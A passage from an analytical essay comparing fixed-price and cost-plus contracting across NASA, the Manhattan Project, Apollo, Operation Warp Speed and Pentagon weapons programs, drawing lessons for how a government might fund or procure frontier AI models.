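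Other NASA partnerships did worse. *How Effective are NASA's Collaborations with Industry?* (Kim, 2023) assessed seven that had produced results and found that three had saved the agency money. Only the cargo program and its successor for astronauts also gave NASA the capability it wanted and helped to create a commercial market. The X-33, a reusable rocket that NASA funded jointly with industry, failed on all three counts. Technical problems led to overruns, and NASA canceled it in 2001 before it ever flew.

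Kim argues that savings depend on other customers sharing the supplier's costs, because if NASA is the only buyer, it must eventually pay everything the company spent, plus a profit. Zapata considers other customers important but not essential. He notes that when he wrote, only two of the rockets and none of the capsules that NASA had bought commercially had found non-government customers.

Frontier AI labs start from a stronger position than SpaceX did, because they already sell their models to businesses and the public. A government could expect a good price if it paid them fixed sums for a version of a model they were building anyway. If the state wanted to keep the model secret, it would be the only customer, and by Kim's reasoning much of the saving would disappear.

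### Two companies on the same terms

NASA used fixed-price contracts again when it hired SpaceX and Boeing to do the same job, taking astronauts to the space station. NASA certified SpaceX's Dragon in 2020, and by the end of September 2026 it had flown 12 crewed missions, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Boeing's Starliner has made three test flights and is still uncertified. The crew of the third flight returned on a Dragon. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that an inspector general's audit published on June 30, 2026, found that NASA didn't know when it would certify Starliner.

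The contract terms can't explain a difference that large, so most of it must come from the companies. While Boeing was building Starliner, it was also building the upper stage at cost-plus, and it was very late on both. NASA paid for the overrun on the upper stage, but Boeing has lost about $2 billion on Starliner, a figure from *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy*, an opinion essay in The Space Review about the limits of fixed prices.

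The protection for taxpayers was good but incomplete. In 2019 NASA OIG questioned $187 million in payments to Boeing that NASA had intended to reduce delays but OIG considered unnecessary. One supplier's troubles can also raise the other's prices. The Space Review reports that the price of a Dragon seat has risen faster than inflation as Starliner has struggled. Efficient contractors also don't have to pass on their savings. SpaceX sells Falcon 9 launches for roughly two to four times its own cost, according to The Space Review.

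Even so, Kim found that the average seat under contract in 2020 cost $69.9 million, compared with the $90.3 million NASA last paid Russia. He also compares the program's development cost of $5.1 billion with $20 billion to $29 billion for Orion, NASA's cost-plus capsule. That comparison is much weaker, since Orion has to survive a trip to the Moon and back.

NASA could tolerate Boeing's failure because it had also hired SpaceX. Its spacesuit program has lost that kind of backup. NASA chose Axiom Space and Collins Aerospace in 2022 to compete at fixed prices, but Collins left two years later because it couldn't meet the schedule. NASA had paid Collins $37 million for four milestones and received some design data but no hardware, according to Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG*. That loss is small compared with what NASA spent on the upper stage. But with Axiom as the only supplier, NASA can no longer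 use competition to hold down the price.

The lunar landers are the best recent test of fixed-price contracting because they are new, difficult and central to Artemis. SpaceX and Blue Origin are developing them at fixed prices, with payment by milestone. NASA OIG's March 2026 audit, *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, found that SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, and concluded that this contracting approach had controlled costs. SpaceX's contract has grown by $253 million since 2021 and Blue Origin's by $13 million since 2023, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*.

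NASA achieved this partly by negotiating some changes that suited both sides and cost the government nothing, according to the audit's text in NASA Watch's *OIG Report* (2026). This shows that changing a fixed-price contract doesn't have to be expensive, although it probably helps that both companies want large rockets for their own purposes.

The low figures may not last. The auditors finished their review before NASA rearranged the Artemis missions in February 2026, and GAO warns that government-imposed changes to these contracts could raise their cost. Neither company has yet landed anyone on the Moon.

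### Does it matter who does the building?

Falcon 9 differed from the upper stage in its contract, builder, owner and customers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Kim and Hyde's *In and Out* (2025) looked only at the builder. It compared the costs of spacecraft that NASA built in-house with the costs of spacecraft that industry built for NASA, using a regression that controlled for mass, risk class and whether the spacecraft went into deep space.

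Industry was generally cheaper, especially for the less demanding missions, which NASA puts in classes C and D. There was no significant difference for the most demanding missions, classes A and B. The builder did not significantly affect a project's total cost in any class, and the spacecraft's mass mattered most.

All of these missions were traditional procurements, in which a public agency leads the project, so the study can't show whether fixed-price contracts beat cost-plus ones. It does suggest that, for the hardest work, the choice between agency staff and a hired contractor may not affect cost very much. That is mildly encouraging for people who want civil servants to train frontier models. But NASA has engineers who know how to build spacecraft and decades of experience doing it, while nearly all experienced builders of frontier models work for private labs. A regression can also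 miss a real difference when there are few large missions to compare.

GAO reports that in February 2026 NASA's administrator ordered the agency to bring core engineering back in-house, arguing that dependence on contractors had eroded its abilities and increased risk. NASA had just lost about 22% of its civil servants to a government-wide reduction, so it will have to rebuild its workforce before it can take the work back. A government AI project with its own staff would be exposed to similar political decisions to cut staff.

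### What this means for cost

NASA's record supports the critics on cost, with some qualifications. When companies designed their own systems and NASA paid fixed sums for results, NASA usually paid close to the agreed price, and the companies bore most of the overruns. On the big cost-plus contracts, NASA paid for its own changes and for the contractors' mistakes. It is much clearer that the fixed-price approach saved money than how much it saved. A factor of two or three seems plausible for cargo, but the tenfold figure for Falcon 9 depends heavily on one cost model and one unusual company.

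The four Artemis contracts also make NASA look worse than it usually is, because the auditors examined systems NASA had just abandoned, partly for being late and expensive. Of the 18 major projects GAO found in development in 2026, only three had overrun their budgets in the previous year. Orion and the upgraded Moon rocket accounted for about 98% of the $501 million in overruns. A probe that maps the edge of the Sun's influence launched three months early and $22 million under its development budget.

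GAO's count somewhat understates overruns, because it measures projects against baselines that NASA may set late. It shows no overrun for the launch tower, whose baseline NASA set in 2024, after years of cost growth. Still, most of NASA's traditional projects don't grow in cost the way the launch tower did. The worst overruns are in large human spaceflight systems that depend on one another, so a change to one forces changes to the rest.

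A fixed price can also be too low to buy anything useful. NASA has paid several companies to land small robotic craft on the Moon, at an average of less than $130 million each. The Space Review counts one success, two partial failures, one outright failure and two cancellations. NASA accepted this risk deliberately because it hoped to create a market, and that may be sensible for small experiments. For a program that had to work the first time, the relevant figure would be the total price of a success, including the failed attempts.

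### What it means for schedule

The evidence that fixed prices make projects finish on time is much weaker. Dragon, the great success of the commercial programs, received certification more than three years after the date in its original contract. GAO found that SpaceX's lunar lander is more than a year behind on its main tests. The company lost three Starship vehicles in flight tests in 2025 and a fourth on the ground. By May 2026 it had not demonstrated the fuel transfer between two ships in orbit that its plan for reaching the Moon requires. A schedule in *NASA's Human Landing System*, a presentation by the program's manager (Creech), still lists that test and Starship's first orbital flight among the steps to come. Blue Origin's rocket exploded on its launch pad in May 2026.

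A fixed-price contractor loses money when it is late, because it must keep paying its staff while it waits for the next milestone payment. That gives it a reason to hurry, but an untested engine may still not work. The contractor may also move its best people to a more profitable project or leave the program, as Collins did.

A late project can still be fast, however, if its deadline was unrealistic. GAO had warned that NASA planned a much faster pace for SpaceX's lander than for other spaceflight programs, even though a lander that carries people is more complex. If SpaceX or Blue Origin lands astronauts in 2028, as NASA now hopes, SpaceX will have taken about seven years from its contract, or Blue Origin about five. The auditors expected Boeing to need almost twelve years to deliver one upper stage. Dragon was certified about six years after its 2014 contract, whereas Orion first carried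 astronauts in April 2026, about 20 years after NASA ordered it in 2006.

The commercial programs look faster on elapsed time, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, NASA moved money and attention away from the upper stage for part of the period, and Orion went through the cancellation of the Moon program it was designed for, so decisions in Washington held both up, as did their contractors. Second, SpaceX had begun work on Starship before NASA hired it, so the seven-year figure leaves out part of the development.

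A government that wanted to limit the cost of an AI project would have good reason to avoid open-ended cost-plus contracts. Stable requirements and steady funding would probably matter more than how contractors are paid if its main goal were speed. Apollo's contractors worked mostly on cost-plus contracts, and the program put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy called for it.

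## Why were the Manhattan Project and Apollo fast?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo paid their biggest contractors mostly on a cost-plus basis, and both finished very close to the dates their leaders had set. They are the best counterexamples to the idea that cost-plus contracts make government projects late. They don't do much to rebut the complaint that these contracts make projects expensive, because both went well over their early cost estimates.

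### DuPont's one-dollar fee

The Manhattan Project was the US effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. A report to President Roosevelt in December 1942 listed about $500 million in spending and said bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test explosion came on July 16, 1945, about two weeks after that period ended. According to Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure*, the project had cost $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, more than four times the amount listed in the report.

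Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge, wanted the chemical company DuPont to make the plutonium. DuPont was reluctant because the project was so large and speculative. It was also sensitive about its image, because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. DuPont eventually agreed to work for one dollar over actual costs, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It also promised to stay out of the bomb business after the war and offered its patents to the government. The plant, at Hanford in Washington State, cost $350 million, and DuPont later agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant on the same terms, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

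DuPont paid no share of any overrun, so it had little financial reason to control costs. But it also had no reason to prolong the job, because its fee was one dollar and every extra month kept its engineers away from profitable work.

Cost reimbursement also let DuPont start early. Work on Hanford began under an informal letter of agreement, about nine months before the two sides wrote down the full scope of the plant in the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The plant was to have three reactors, a fuel factory and two separation plants. It is hard to imagine a company quoting a fixed price for that in 1942, when nobody had built a full-scale reactor.

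DuPont's engineers gave the reactors about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for, as a margin for error. The first reactor lost power soon after it started up in September 1944, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame the problem by loading the extra tubes. A contractor working for a fixed price would have had a good reason to leave out those tubes.

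Groves didn't know which method would yield enough bomb material, so he paid for several at once. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium in three ways while Hanford made plutonium. None of the uranium processes did well enough alone, so the operators fed the output of one into the next. The project directly employed over 125,000 people at its peak and, by one estimate, used more than half of all Army construction labor in 1943, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4% of the cost.

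Groves could also decide quickly. Within days of taking charge in September 1942, he approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site and obtained the right to claim top priority for scarce materials. He answered to a very small committee, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. That secrecy spared him the annual budget fights that most large programs face.

### Apollo's change of contract

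In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA did it in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The agency later put Apollo's total cost at $25.4 billion, about a quarter more than the early official estimate of about $20 billion. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had given Washington that estimate after roughly doubling his staff's figure.

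The individual contracts grew much faster. NASA hired Grumman to build the lunar lander for $385 million, including a fixed fee of just over $25 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. By early 1966 the figure was $1.42 billion. North American Aviation's contract for the main spacecraft began at $938.4 million, and a 1964 amendment added $496 million, according to NASA. When NASA renegotiated the contract in 1965, the estimate was about $2.2 billion.

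Some of this growth paid for extra work. North American's amendment, for example, covered five more flight spacecraft, and the later Grumman figure covered the program through 1969. The program total also grew less than the contracts did because Webb, unlike the contractors, had left himself a margin.

The first contracts for all three stages of the Saturn V, Apollo's Moon rocket, also had fixed fees. NASA had begun to doubt this approach by 1962, when its deputies discussed incentive fees with the Pentagon. But it converted few contracts to incentive fees over the next two years. Critics of the change said long negotiations tied up engineers who could have been working on hardware.

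Grumman's experience suggests the critics had a point. In the spring of 1965, a NASA official thought the first lander would be a year late, and Congress was tightening the budget. NASA tried to move Grumman to an incentive contract, but three weeks of talks ended in deadlock. NASA then capped the company's spending for several months until Grumman could show it had costs under control. The two sides agreed on terms in December. According to Apollo Explorer, George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, had told his managers that the incentives must prioritize schedule, then cost, then performance.

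It is unclear how much the new fees achieved. NASA put $26.2 million of rewards for early delivery into the contracts for the rocket's first and third stages. GAO later concluded that NASA hadn't needed the rewards, because the second stage was at least five months behind and the others would have had to wait for it. NASA disagreed, arguing that the rewards had reduced costs and helped stabilize the schedule. But its next contracts for those two stages included only penalties for lateness.

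NASA had planned to convert the second-stage contract too, but never did because of problems with the work. The stage furthest behind schedule therefore kept its fixed fee. This doesn't show that the fixed fee caused the delay, because the problems came before NASA's decision to keep it.

Apollo's contractors did much of the design work under fixed fees, but most of the flights took place under incentive fees, so we can't tell from this which kind of fee works better. Apollo does show that a cost-plus program can meet a hard deadline even when its contractors are struggling. One reason it met the deadline is that NASA had enough good engineers and managers to see what was going wrong. In 1965 the Apollo program director, Samuel Phillips, led a detailed review of North American, which had schedule, cost and performance problems on both the spacecraft and the rocket's second stage. According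 to NASA, a Senate committee later praised the review's thoroughness, although the committee was investigating the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its program for COVID-19 vaccines, on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Americans got their first shots on December 14. Developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more.

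Private companies developed the vaccines, and the government divided its funding among six candidates. The first production orders were each for 100 million doses, but their terms varied. The amounts and payment terms come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Company | First production order | When the government paid | US emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | on delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
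| Moderna | $1.2 billion | at milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | at milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | at milestones | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | at milestones | never |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | at milestones | never |

So orders worth $4.6 billion went to companies whose vaccines came too late for the first campaign or never reached Americans at all. The government accepted this risk in advance. It paid companies to make doses while trials were still running and to throw them away if the vaccine failed. *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) calls this "at-risk" manufacturing. Moderna could also earn $3 per dose on top of its $12.25 price if regulators authorized its vaccine by the end of January 2021.

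By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion to Operation Warp Speed. The program was better at developing vaccines than at producing them. Companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), and the program had missed its production goal.

Pfizer finished first, and it had the contract with the least government involvement. The US government paid nothing toward development and promised only to buy the vaccine at $19.50 a dose. This is good evidence that a purchase commitment can be enough, although Pfizer could easily afford the risk and its partner BioNTech had funding from the German government.

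The arrangement also gave the government much less insight into Pfizer's work than into that of the other five companies, which let officials into their factories. Pfizer's contract was also the only one without a clause letting someone else make the vaccine if the company pulled out. A government that bought AI models this way would probably know little about how the lab had trained them.

### What the fast programs shared

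Outsiders could check whether each of the three programs had met its goal, which was to explode a bomb, land on the Moon, or get a vaccine authorized. Each program also had a president's backing over rival claims on money and materials. Warp Speed, for example, put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act so that suppliers would fill vaccine makers' orders first.

The US government funded both the Manhattan Project and Apollo before anyone could prove that they would work. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, puts spending on each at about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which is roughly right for their peak years.

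Leaders could also make large decisions without being overruled. In 1963, Mueller decided that the Saturn V would fly with all its stages live on its first test, although many of his engineers wanted to test them one at a time. This saved several flights and probably a year or more.

Finally, the programs tolerated waste. Groves built plants he might not need, and Warp Speed bought vaccines that nobody in the United States received. A cost-conscious manager would have waited to see which method worked and finished later.

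These features are easy to find in famous successes. They explain speed only if slow or failed programs lacked them.

### The airplane that never flew

From 1946 to 1961 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber, which could have stayed in the air far longer than one that burned fuel. The program cost about $1.04 billion, according to GAO's review. Its main contractors had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, as Apollo's did at first. Like Groves, its managers paid for two routes at once. General Electric designed an engine in which air passed straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney used liquid metal to carry heat to the air. No plane ever flew on nuclear power, and nobody built a prototype.

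The program had plenty of money and tolerated a lot of waste. It spent $8 million on a hangar and test building in Idaho that was still used as a storeroom in 1962. From 1952 it also had a single manager, an Air Force officer who also ran the aircraft reactor branch at the Atomic Energy Commission.

But that manager couldn't settle what the program was for. GAO counted eight successive versions of the program between 1952 and 1961, some aimed at a working weapon, some at a demonstration flight and some at research alone. In early 1957 the program lost its flight objective for about two months. The Pentagon once took more than two years to answer a question that the commission considered vital.

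The project's priority also rose and fell. In 1948 a congressional board urged that it have the highest priority in atomic research, according to *Giving Wings To The Atom*. But the Air Force had begun work on ballistic missiles at about the same time as the plane, and ordinary bombers were improving quickly, so the case for a nuclear bomber weakened with each advance.

Haste added to the nuclear aircraft program's problems. In 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained that the program had spent most of its money on attempts to find a short cut to early flight, and very little on a high-performance reactor. He thought that after 13 years it was still at least four years from a plane that could "just barely fly".

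GAO blamed the unstable objectives, though it didn't judge whether each change had been reasonable. The Air Force replied that the goal had shifted because its own needs and estimates of what was technically possible kept changing. If so, the instability was partly a symptom of technical uncertainty. A president finds it easier to support a project that is making progress, and Groves might have lost Roosevelt's support if the first reactors had failed.

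The plane was also harder to build, relative to what engineers knew. A 1948 study had predicted that it would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. By that estimate, the program was neither late nor over budget when Kennedy canceled it in March 1961, eight weeks before he proposed the Moon landing. The University of Wisconsin quotes him as saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still "very remote". General Electric thought the real reason was that the military no longer had a specific need for it.

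One failure can't establish which conditions matter most, but this one narrows the list. Parallel routes, generous funding and a willingness to waste money didn't make up for an unsettled goal, wavering support and a technology that wasn't ready.

### Does this apply to AI?

The historian Tooze (2026) suspects in *Against historic normalization* that people choose historical analogies because the events ended well. That would explain why politicians call for a Manhattan Project for AI and never mention the failed nuclear airplane project.

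Other critics object to the substance of the comparison. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project*, Chessen and Martell point out that the Manhattan Project aimed at a single use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that has already spread around the world. Former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman argues in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that governments can no longer hope to monopolize the technology.

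Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the comparison is useful as a warning about giving a few individuals enormous responsibility. But much of the harm from AI would come from people misusing a model after a company releases it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Groves had done his job once the bombs worked, but the head of an AI project would still have to decide who could use the model and for what, and would probably already be training its successor.

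Chessen and Martell would rather copy Apollo, because it was open, civilian and good for the wider economy. Their version would have seven aims, including public education, a national data infrastructure, more energy and diplomacy with China. These may all be worthwhile, but Apollo was fast largely because it had one aim. With seven, managers would find it difficult to tell when the program was finished, or to decide which aim to cut back when money ran short.

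Tolerance of waste withstands these objections better than the other conditions the fast programs shared, because a government could still pay for several training methods at once. That would also answer part of Thierer's free-market objection to a single national project, since Groves ran rival methods inside one organization. But parallel AI projects would compete for the same chips and the same few researchers.

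Having money before it is needed still matters too, but a government would add less of it than it did in 1942 or 1961, when no company was going to build a plutonium plant or go to the Moon on its own. Private AI labs already raise huge sums before they have the revenue to justify them, and they have managers who can make decisions. Political priority could help with things that money can't buy quickly, such as permits and earlier delivery of equipment, provided that priority outlasted a change of president.

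Some people would therefore copy Warp Speed instead. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes that the government set targets and coordinate computing power while companies do most of the work. He cites a workshop of forecasters and policy experts who doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, because the talent is specialized and works in private labs. Laye is certain that such a program could, within a year, produce an AI able to do ten years of AI research in one, but he gives no good reason for that confidence. His model does suit an industry that already exists, much as Warp Speed relied on vaccine technology that companies had largely developed beforehand.

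Even a Warp Speed for AI would need a goal, and the critics' objections are strongest on this condition. Vaccine makers knew what they had to show, and a regulator decided whether they had shown it. A government could set a comparable target for AI, such as a model that passes agreed tests by a certain date while its weights stay in a secure facility. But private labs might pass the same tests first. Officials would then have to choose between finishing an outdated model and changing the target. Managers of the nuclear airplane repeatedly faced roughly the same choice because of missiles and better bombers.

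## What does defense procurement add?

The Pentagon runs far more large development programs than NASA, under both kinds of contract, and most of them are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The 43 major programs that had delivered a first usable version took an average of 11 years to do so. Another 17 that were still working toward one expected to average more than 12 years. GAO thinks that average will rise, because it leaves out six programs, most of them long delayed, that haven't set new delivery dates.

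Costs are rising too. Of the 72 major programs with cost data, 46 reported increases over the previous year, worth $122 billion in total, while 16 reported decreases worth $47 billion. Some of the increase comes from buying more rather than paying more for the same thing. The aircraft carrier program, for example, became more expensive partly because the Navy plans to buy more carriers.

GAO blames optimistic schedules, software problems, poor test results and, above all, technology that wasn't ready. Since 2018, 40 programs have used a procedure meant to produce results within five years, and 18 of them began with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter began with mature technology and reached full production in under five years.

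The assessment lists each program's contract type but doesn't compare cost growth by type. That comparison would be misleading anyway, because officials tend to choose cost-plus for harder work. Studying individual programs is more useful than comparing contract types, because the record shows who made which mistake and who paid for it.

### The KC-46 tanker

In 2011 the Air Force hired Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into the KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight. The development contract capped the price at $4.9 billion and made Boeing pay any costs above that. The aircraft had fixed prices. Boeing deliberately bid too low and expected to make up the difference later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

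Defense News (2026) reported that Boeing had lost more than $8 billion on the KC-46 program by January 2026. *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* (Everstine, 2026) puts the total overrun at $9.55 billion. Both figures are well above the ceiling for the whole development contract.

The tanker was late despite these losses. Boeing was supposed to deliver 18 fully equipped aircraft by August 2017, but the first KC-46 entered service in January 2019. Seven years later, Boeing had delivered 101 aircraft but not all of the refueling pods in the original package. The decision to approve full-rate production is about nine years late, according to GAO's *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026).

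The main problem is the camera system that a crew member uses to steer the refueling boom. It gives poor depth perception, so the boom can scratch a stealth aircraft's coating and make the aircraft visible to radar. Meanwhile, the Air Force relies on tankers that entered service from 1957 onward and expects to fly them until at least 2050.

The contract protected taxpayers from most of the cost. In 2019 GAO credited this protection to the fixed price and a clause that required Boeing to correct deficiencies. The Air Force was withholding 20% of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing corrected them, but it expected to pay more than $300 million toward the fixes.

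Some of the remaining savings may also disappear. The Air Force plans to buy up to 75 more KC-46s without a competition, and Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that the company would "get to reprice". The original contract did not limit what Boeing could charge for later aircraft. A government that got a bargain on its first AI model could have the same problem with the second if it depended on one lab by then.

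### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, the United States' silo-based nuclear missile. Northrop Grumman won the $13.3 billion development contract in 2020. The contract is cost-plus with an incentive fee, so Northrop bears at most a small share of any overrun.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a program's cost per unit rises too far. If that cost reaches 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one, the program must end unless the defense secretary certifies that it is essential. The Sentinel missile program crossed that threshold in January 2024. The Pentagon certified it six months later, with a new estimate of $141 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate.

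The Pentagon also revoked Sentinel's approval for full development and expected to decide on a new one by the end of 2026, according to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026). GAO says it is still unclear whether the 2024 estimates are reliable.

Much of the growth came from construction. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* that the program has to replace more than 600 facilities in five states. The Air Force had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but later concluded it needed new ones. In 2026, more than five years after development began, engineers were still designing the new silo and its launch control center.

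This is the same mistake NASA made with its launch tower, on a much larger scale. Even with a fixed price, no one in 2020 would have known what the silos would cost, and if Northrop had lost tens of billions of dollars on a nuclear missile, the government would almost certainly have had to rescue the company.

### The B-21 bomber

The Air Force mixed the two approaches for the B-21, its new stealth bomber. Northrop Grumman is developing the aircraft under a cost-plus contract with an incentive fee, but it agreed to fixed prices for the first 21 production aircraft when it won the competition in 2015.

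The B-21 first flew in November 2023, eight years after the contract. The Air Force has said the average price remains below its original limit of $550 million per aircraft in 2010 dollars. Northrop took a loss of about $1.6 billion on the early production aircraft in January 2024, and another $477 million in April 2025 as it changed its production process (Losey, 2025, *Northrop loses $477M on B-21 bomber as it revamps production process*).

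So the government paid for the uncertain engineering, and Northrop paid when the aircraft cost more to build than the company had promised. It also helped that a small Air Force office ran the program and tried to keep the requirements stable, and that Northrop already had experience with stealth bombers.

Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the B-21's success because much of the program is secret. GAO's annual assessment leaves out some classified programs and has no entry for the B-21, so the evidence comes mostly from the Air Force and Northrop.

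For frontier AI, the equivalent would be to reimburse a lab's research and training costs, then pay a fixed price for running the finished model. That division seems sensible, but training the next model might take up most of the budget, and that work would always be cost-plus.

### Why the Pentagon gave up on fixed-price development

In 2022 NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, called cost-plus contracts a "plague" on his agency. Acquisition Talk's blog post *NASA's administrator says cost-plus is a "plague"* observed that the Pentagon was moving toward cost-plus at the same time.

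Boeing built the KC-46 tanker under a fixed-price contract. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer during the program, said it would have gone better at cost-plus because the government would have supervised Boeing "more aggressively". Boeing also lost money on its fixed-price contracts for a training jet, a refueling drone and the new presidential aircraft. Together with the KC-46 and Starliner, these programs helped bring its defense unit's losses to nearly $5 billion in 2024, according to Defense One's *Boeing's defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025).

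Contractors then became much warier of fixed-price development, and the Pentagon can't insist on a fixed price if no capable contractor will accept one. Aviation Week's *Boeing* attributes the company's recent growth in defense partly to new programs whose contract types avoid the pitfalls of fixed-price development.

NASA had more success partly because it let SpaceX design a rocket that other customers would also use. Boeing had to build a tanker to the Air Force's specification, had few other buyers for it, and had to price production aircraft before finishing the design.

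Acquisition Talk credits NASA's success with SpaceX to milestone payments, which let the agency drop a company that failed, and argues that neither contract type is the main issue. The argument is persuasive, but this approach requires a second supplier, as Starliner's delays showed.

NASA has since moved in the other direction with HALO, and the April 2026 executive order pushes the Pentagon back toward fixed prices, except for research and development. Both agencies seem to move away from whichever contract type they were using when a program last went embarrassingly wrong.

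### What happens when suppliers merge

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon encouraged its contractors to merge. The five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract dollars rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018).

Carril and Duggan (2018), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, studied the effects of defense industry mergers by comparing markets for military products that the mergers affected to different degrees. In markets that became more concentrated, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition or after receiving a single bid, and it shifted from fixed-price toward cost-plus contracts.

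More surprisingly, they found no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of large weapons or the Pentagon's total spending on the products affected. They infer that the government's buying power held prices down, since it is often the only customer.

Sentinel suggests how a merger can remove competition. In 2018 Northrop bought Orbital ATK, one of only two American makers of large solid-fuel rocket motors. Boeing, the other competitor for Sentinel, complained that this gave Northrop an unfair advantage and withdrew in 2019, leaving Northrop as the only bidder. Nobody can know whether a rival would have noticed the problem with the silos, but the Air Force had no second design or price to compare with Northrop's.

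A state that merged the leading AI labs into one supplier should therefore expect to pay it on a cost-plus basis, without competition. It might also pay more, but that is less certain. Private labs now have customers all over the world, so no government has the power over them that the Pentagon has over a missile maker. A merged lab that worked only for the state would be easier to bargain with, but the state would have to pay all its costs.

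The study is also weak evidence about a complete monopoly, because the mergers of the 1990s left several large contractors in business. It measured what the Pentagon paid and left out the better weapons that the companies that disappeared might have designed. For AI, losing that kind of innovation could matter more than any increase in price, because labs learn a great deal from one another's successes and have strong reasons to catch up.

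### Why written requirements fail for software

The Pentagon traditionally decides what a weapon must do, fixes the cost and schedule, and only then designs it. A 12-year program that delivered today would have begun in 2014. No official could have written a useful specification for today's language models then, because Google researchers didn't publish the transformer, the design those models are based on, until 2017.

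The Pentagon has the same problem with much simpler software. Air Force officials told GAO that the KC-46's software was already out of date when Boeing delivered the first aircraft. On Sentinel, programmers had written only about 18% of the code by early 2026. The total had barely changed in over a year because the team had gone back to work on the requirements.

The worst recent example is OCX, the ground system meant to control the newest GPS satellites. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on it, mostly through a cost-plus contract with Raytheon. GAO warned in 2019 that the developers weren't acting on feedback from users and that the list of unresolved problems was growing. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling the system.

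Fixed prices and a well-known technology company don't solve this either. In 2018 the Army hired Microsoft to develop augmented-reality goggles for soldiers, using a flexible contract that avoids most of the normal purchasing rules. It later bought almost 10,000 headsets at fixed prices. The effort cost about $1.3 billion by GAO's figures. Soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and the headsets will stay in storage.

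The Army had started producing the first version despite negative feedback from soldiers who tested it, and never tested the second version under realistic conditions. Microsoft delivered what the Army had ordered, so a cost report would have shown little wrong. This is a serious risk for AI too, because a model can do well on an agreed test and still be of little use to the people meant to work with it.

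Companies that develop software well usually release a basic version early, see how people use it, and then decide what to build next. GAO calls this iterative development and has urged it on the Pentagon for years. It suits frontier AI, but it makes a firm price hard to set. Paying for a team's time, or for a series of short pieces of work, fits better than a single large contract, whether fixed-price or cost-plus.

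### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has adopted much of this thinking on paper. In March 2025 the defense secretary made a software procurement procedure the preferred route for all software in weapons. Programs that use it write short statements of need instead of long specifications, agree with users on how often users will give feedback, and are supposed to have usable software within a year of first spending money.

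An executive order in April 2025 called for faster buying across the Defense Department. In November the Pentagon published a strategy for managing weapons in groups, so that one official could shift effort between related programs instead of defending each one separately. Congress then wrote related changes into the annual defense law, including a stronger preference for commercial products.

It is too early to expect finished weapons from these reforms, and the first signs are mixed. The Air Force has moved the F-22 fighter's software work to the new procedure, which officials say lets them set priorities across several upgrades. Sentinel's managers now plan to launch the first test missiles from an above-ground pad in 2027 instead of waiting for a silo. But GAO found that most programs still hadn't adopted the approach of starting with a basic version, and that the average delivery time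 had increased.

The services are also reluctant to give up control. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (December 3, 2026) compared their reform plans with the practices of leading companies. The plans let more people advise the officials in charge of each group of weapons. But they didn't fully commit to iterative development or give those officials enough power to make trade-offs, partly because the services were hesitant.

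Staffing is another obstacle. Most program offices told GAO that they had trouble with their acquisition workforce and weren't replacing people who left. The office developing the E-7A, a radar aircraft, lost eight civilians to the government's resignation program and couldn't fill 23 vacancies because of a hiring freeze. Buying in small steps takes more technical judgment, because officials have to decide repeatedly what is worth continuing.

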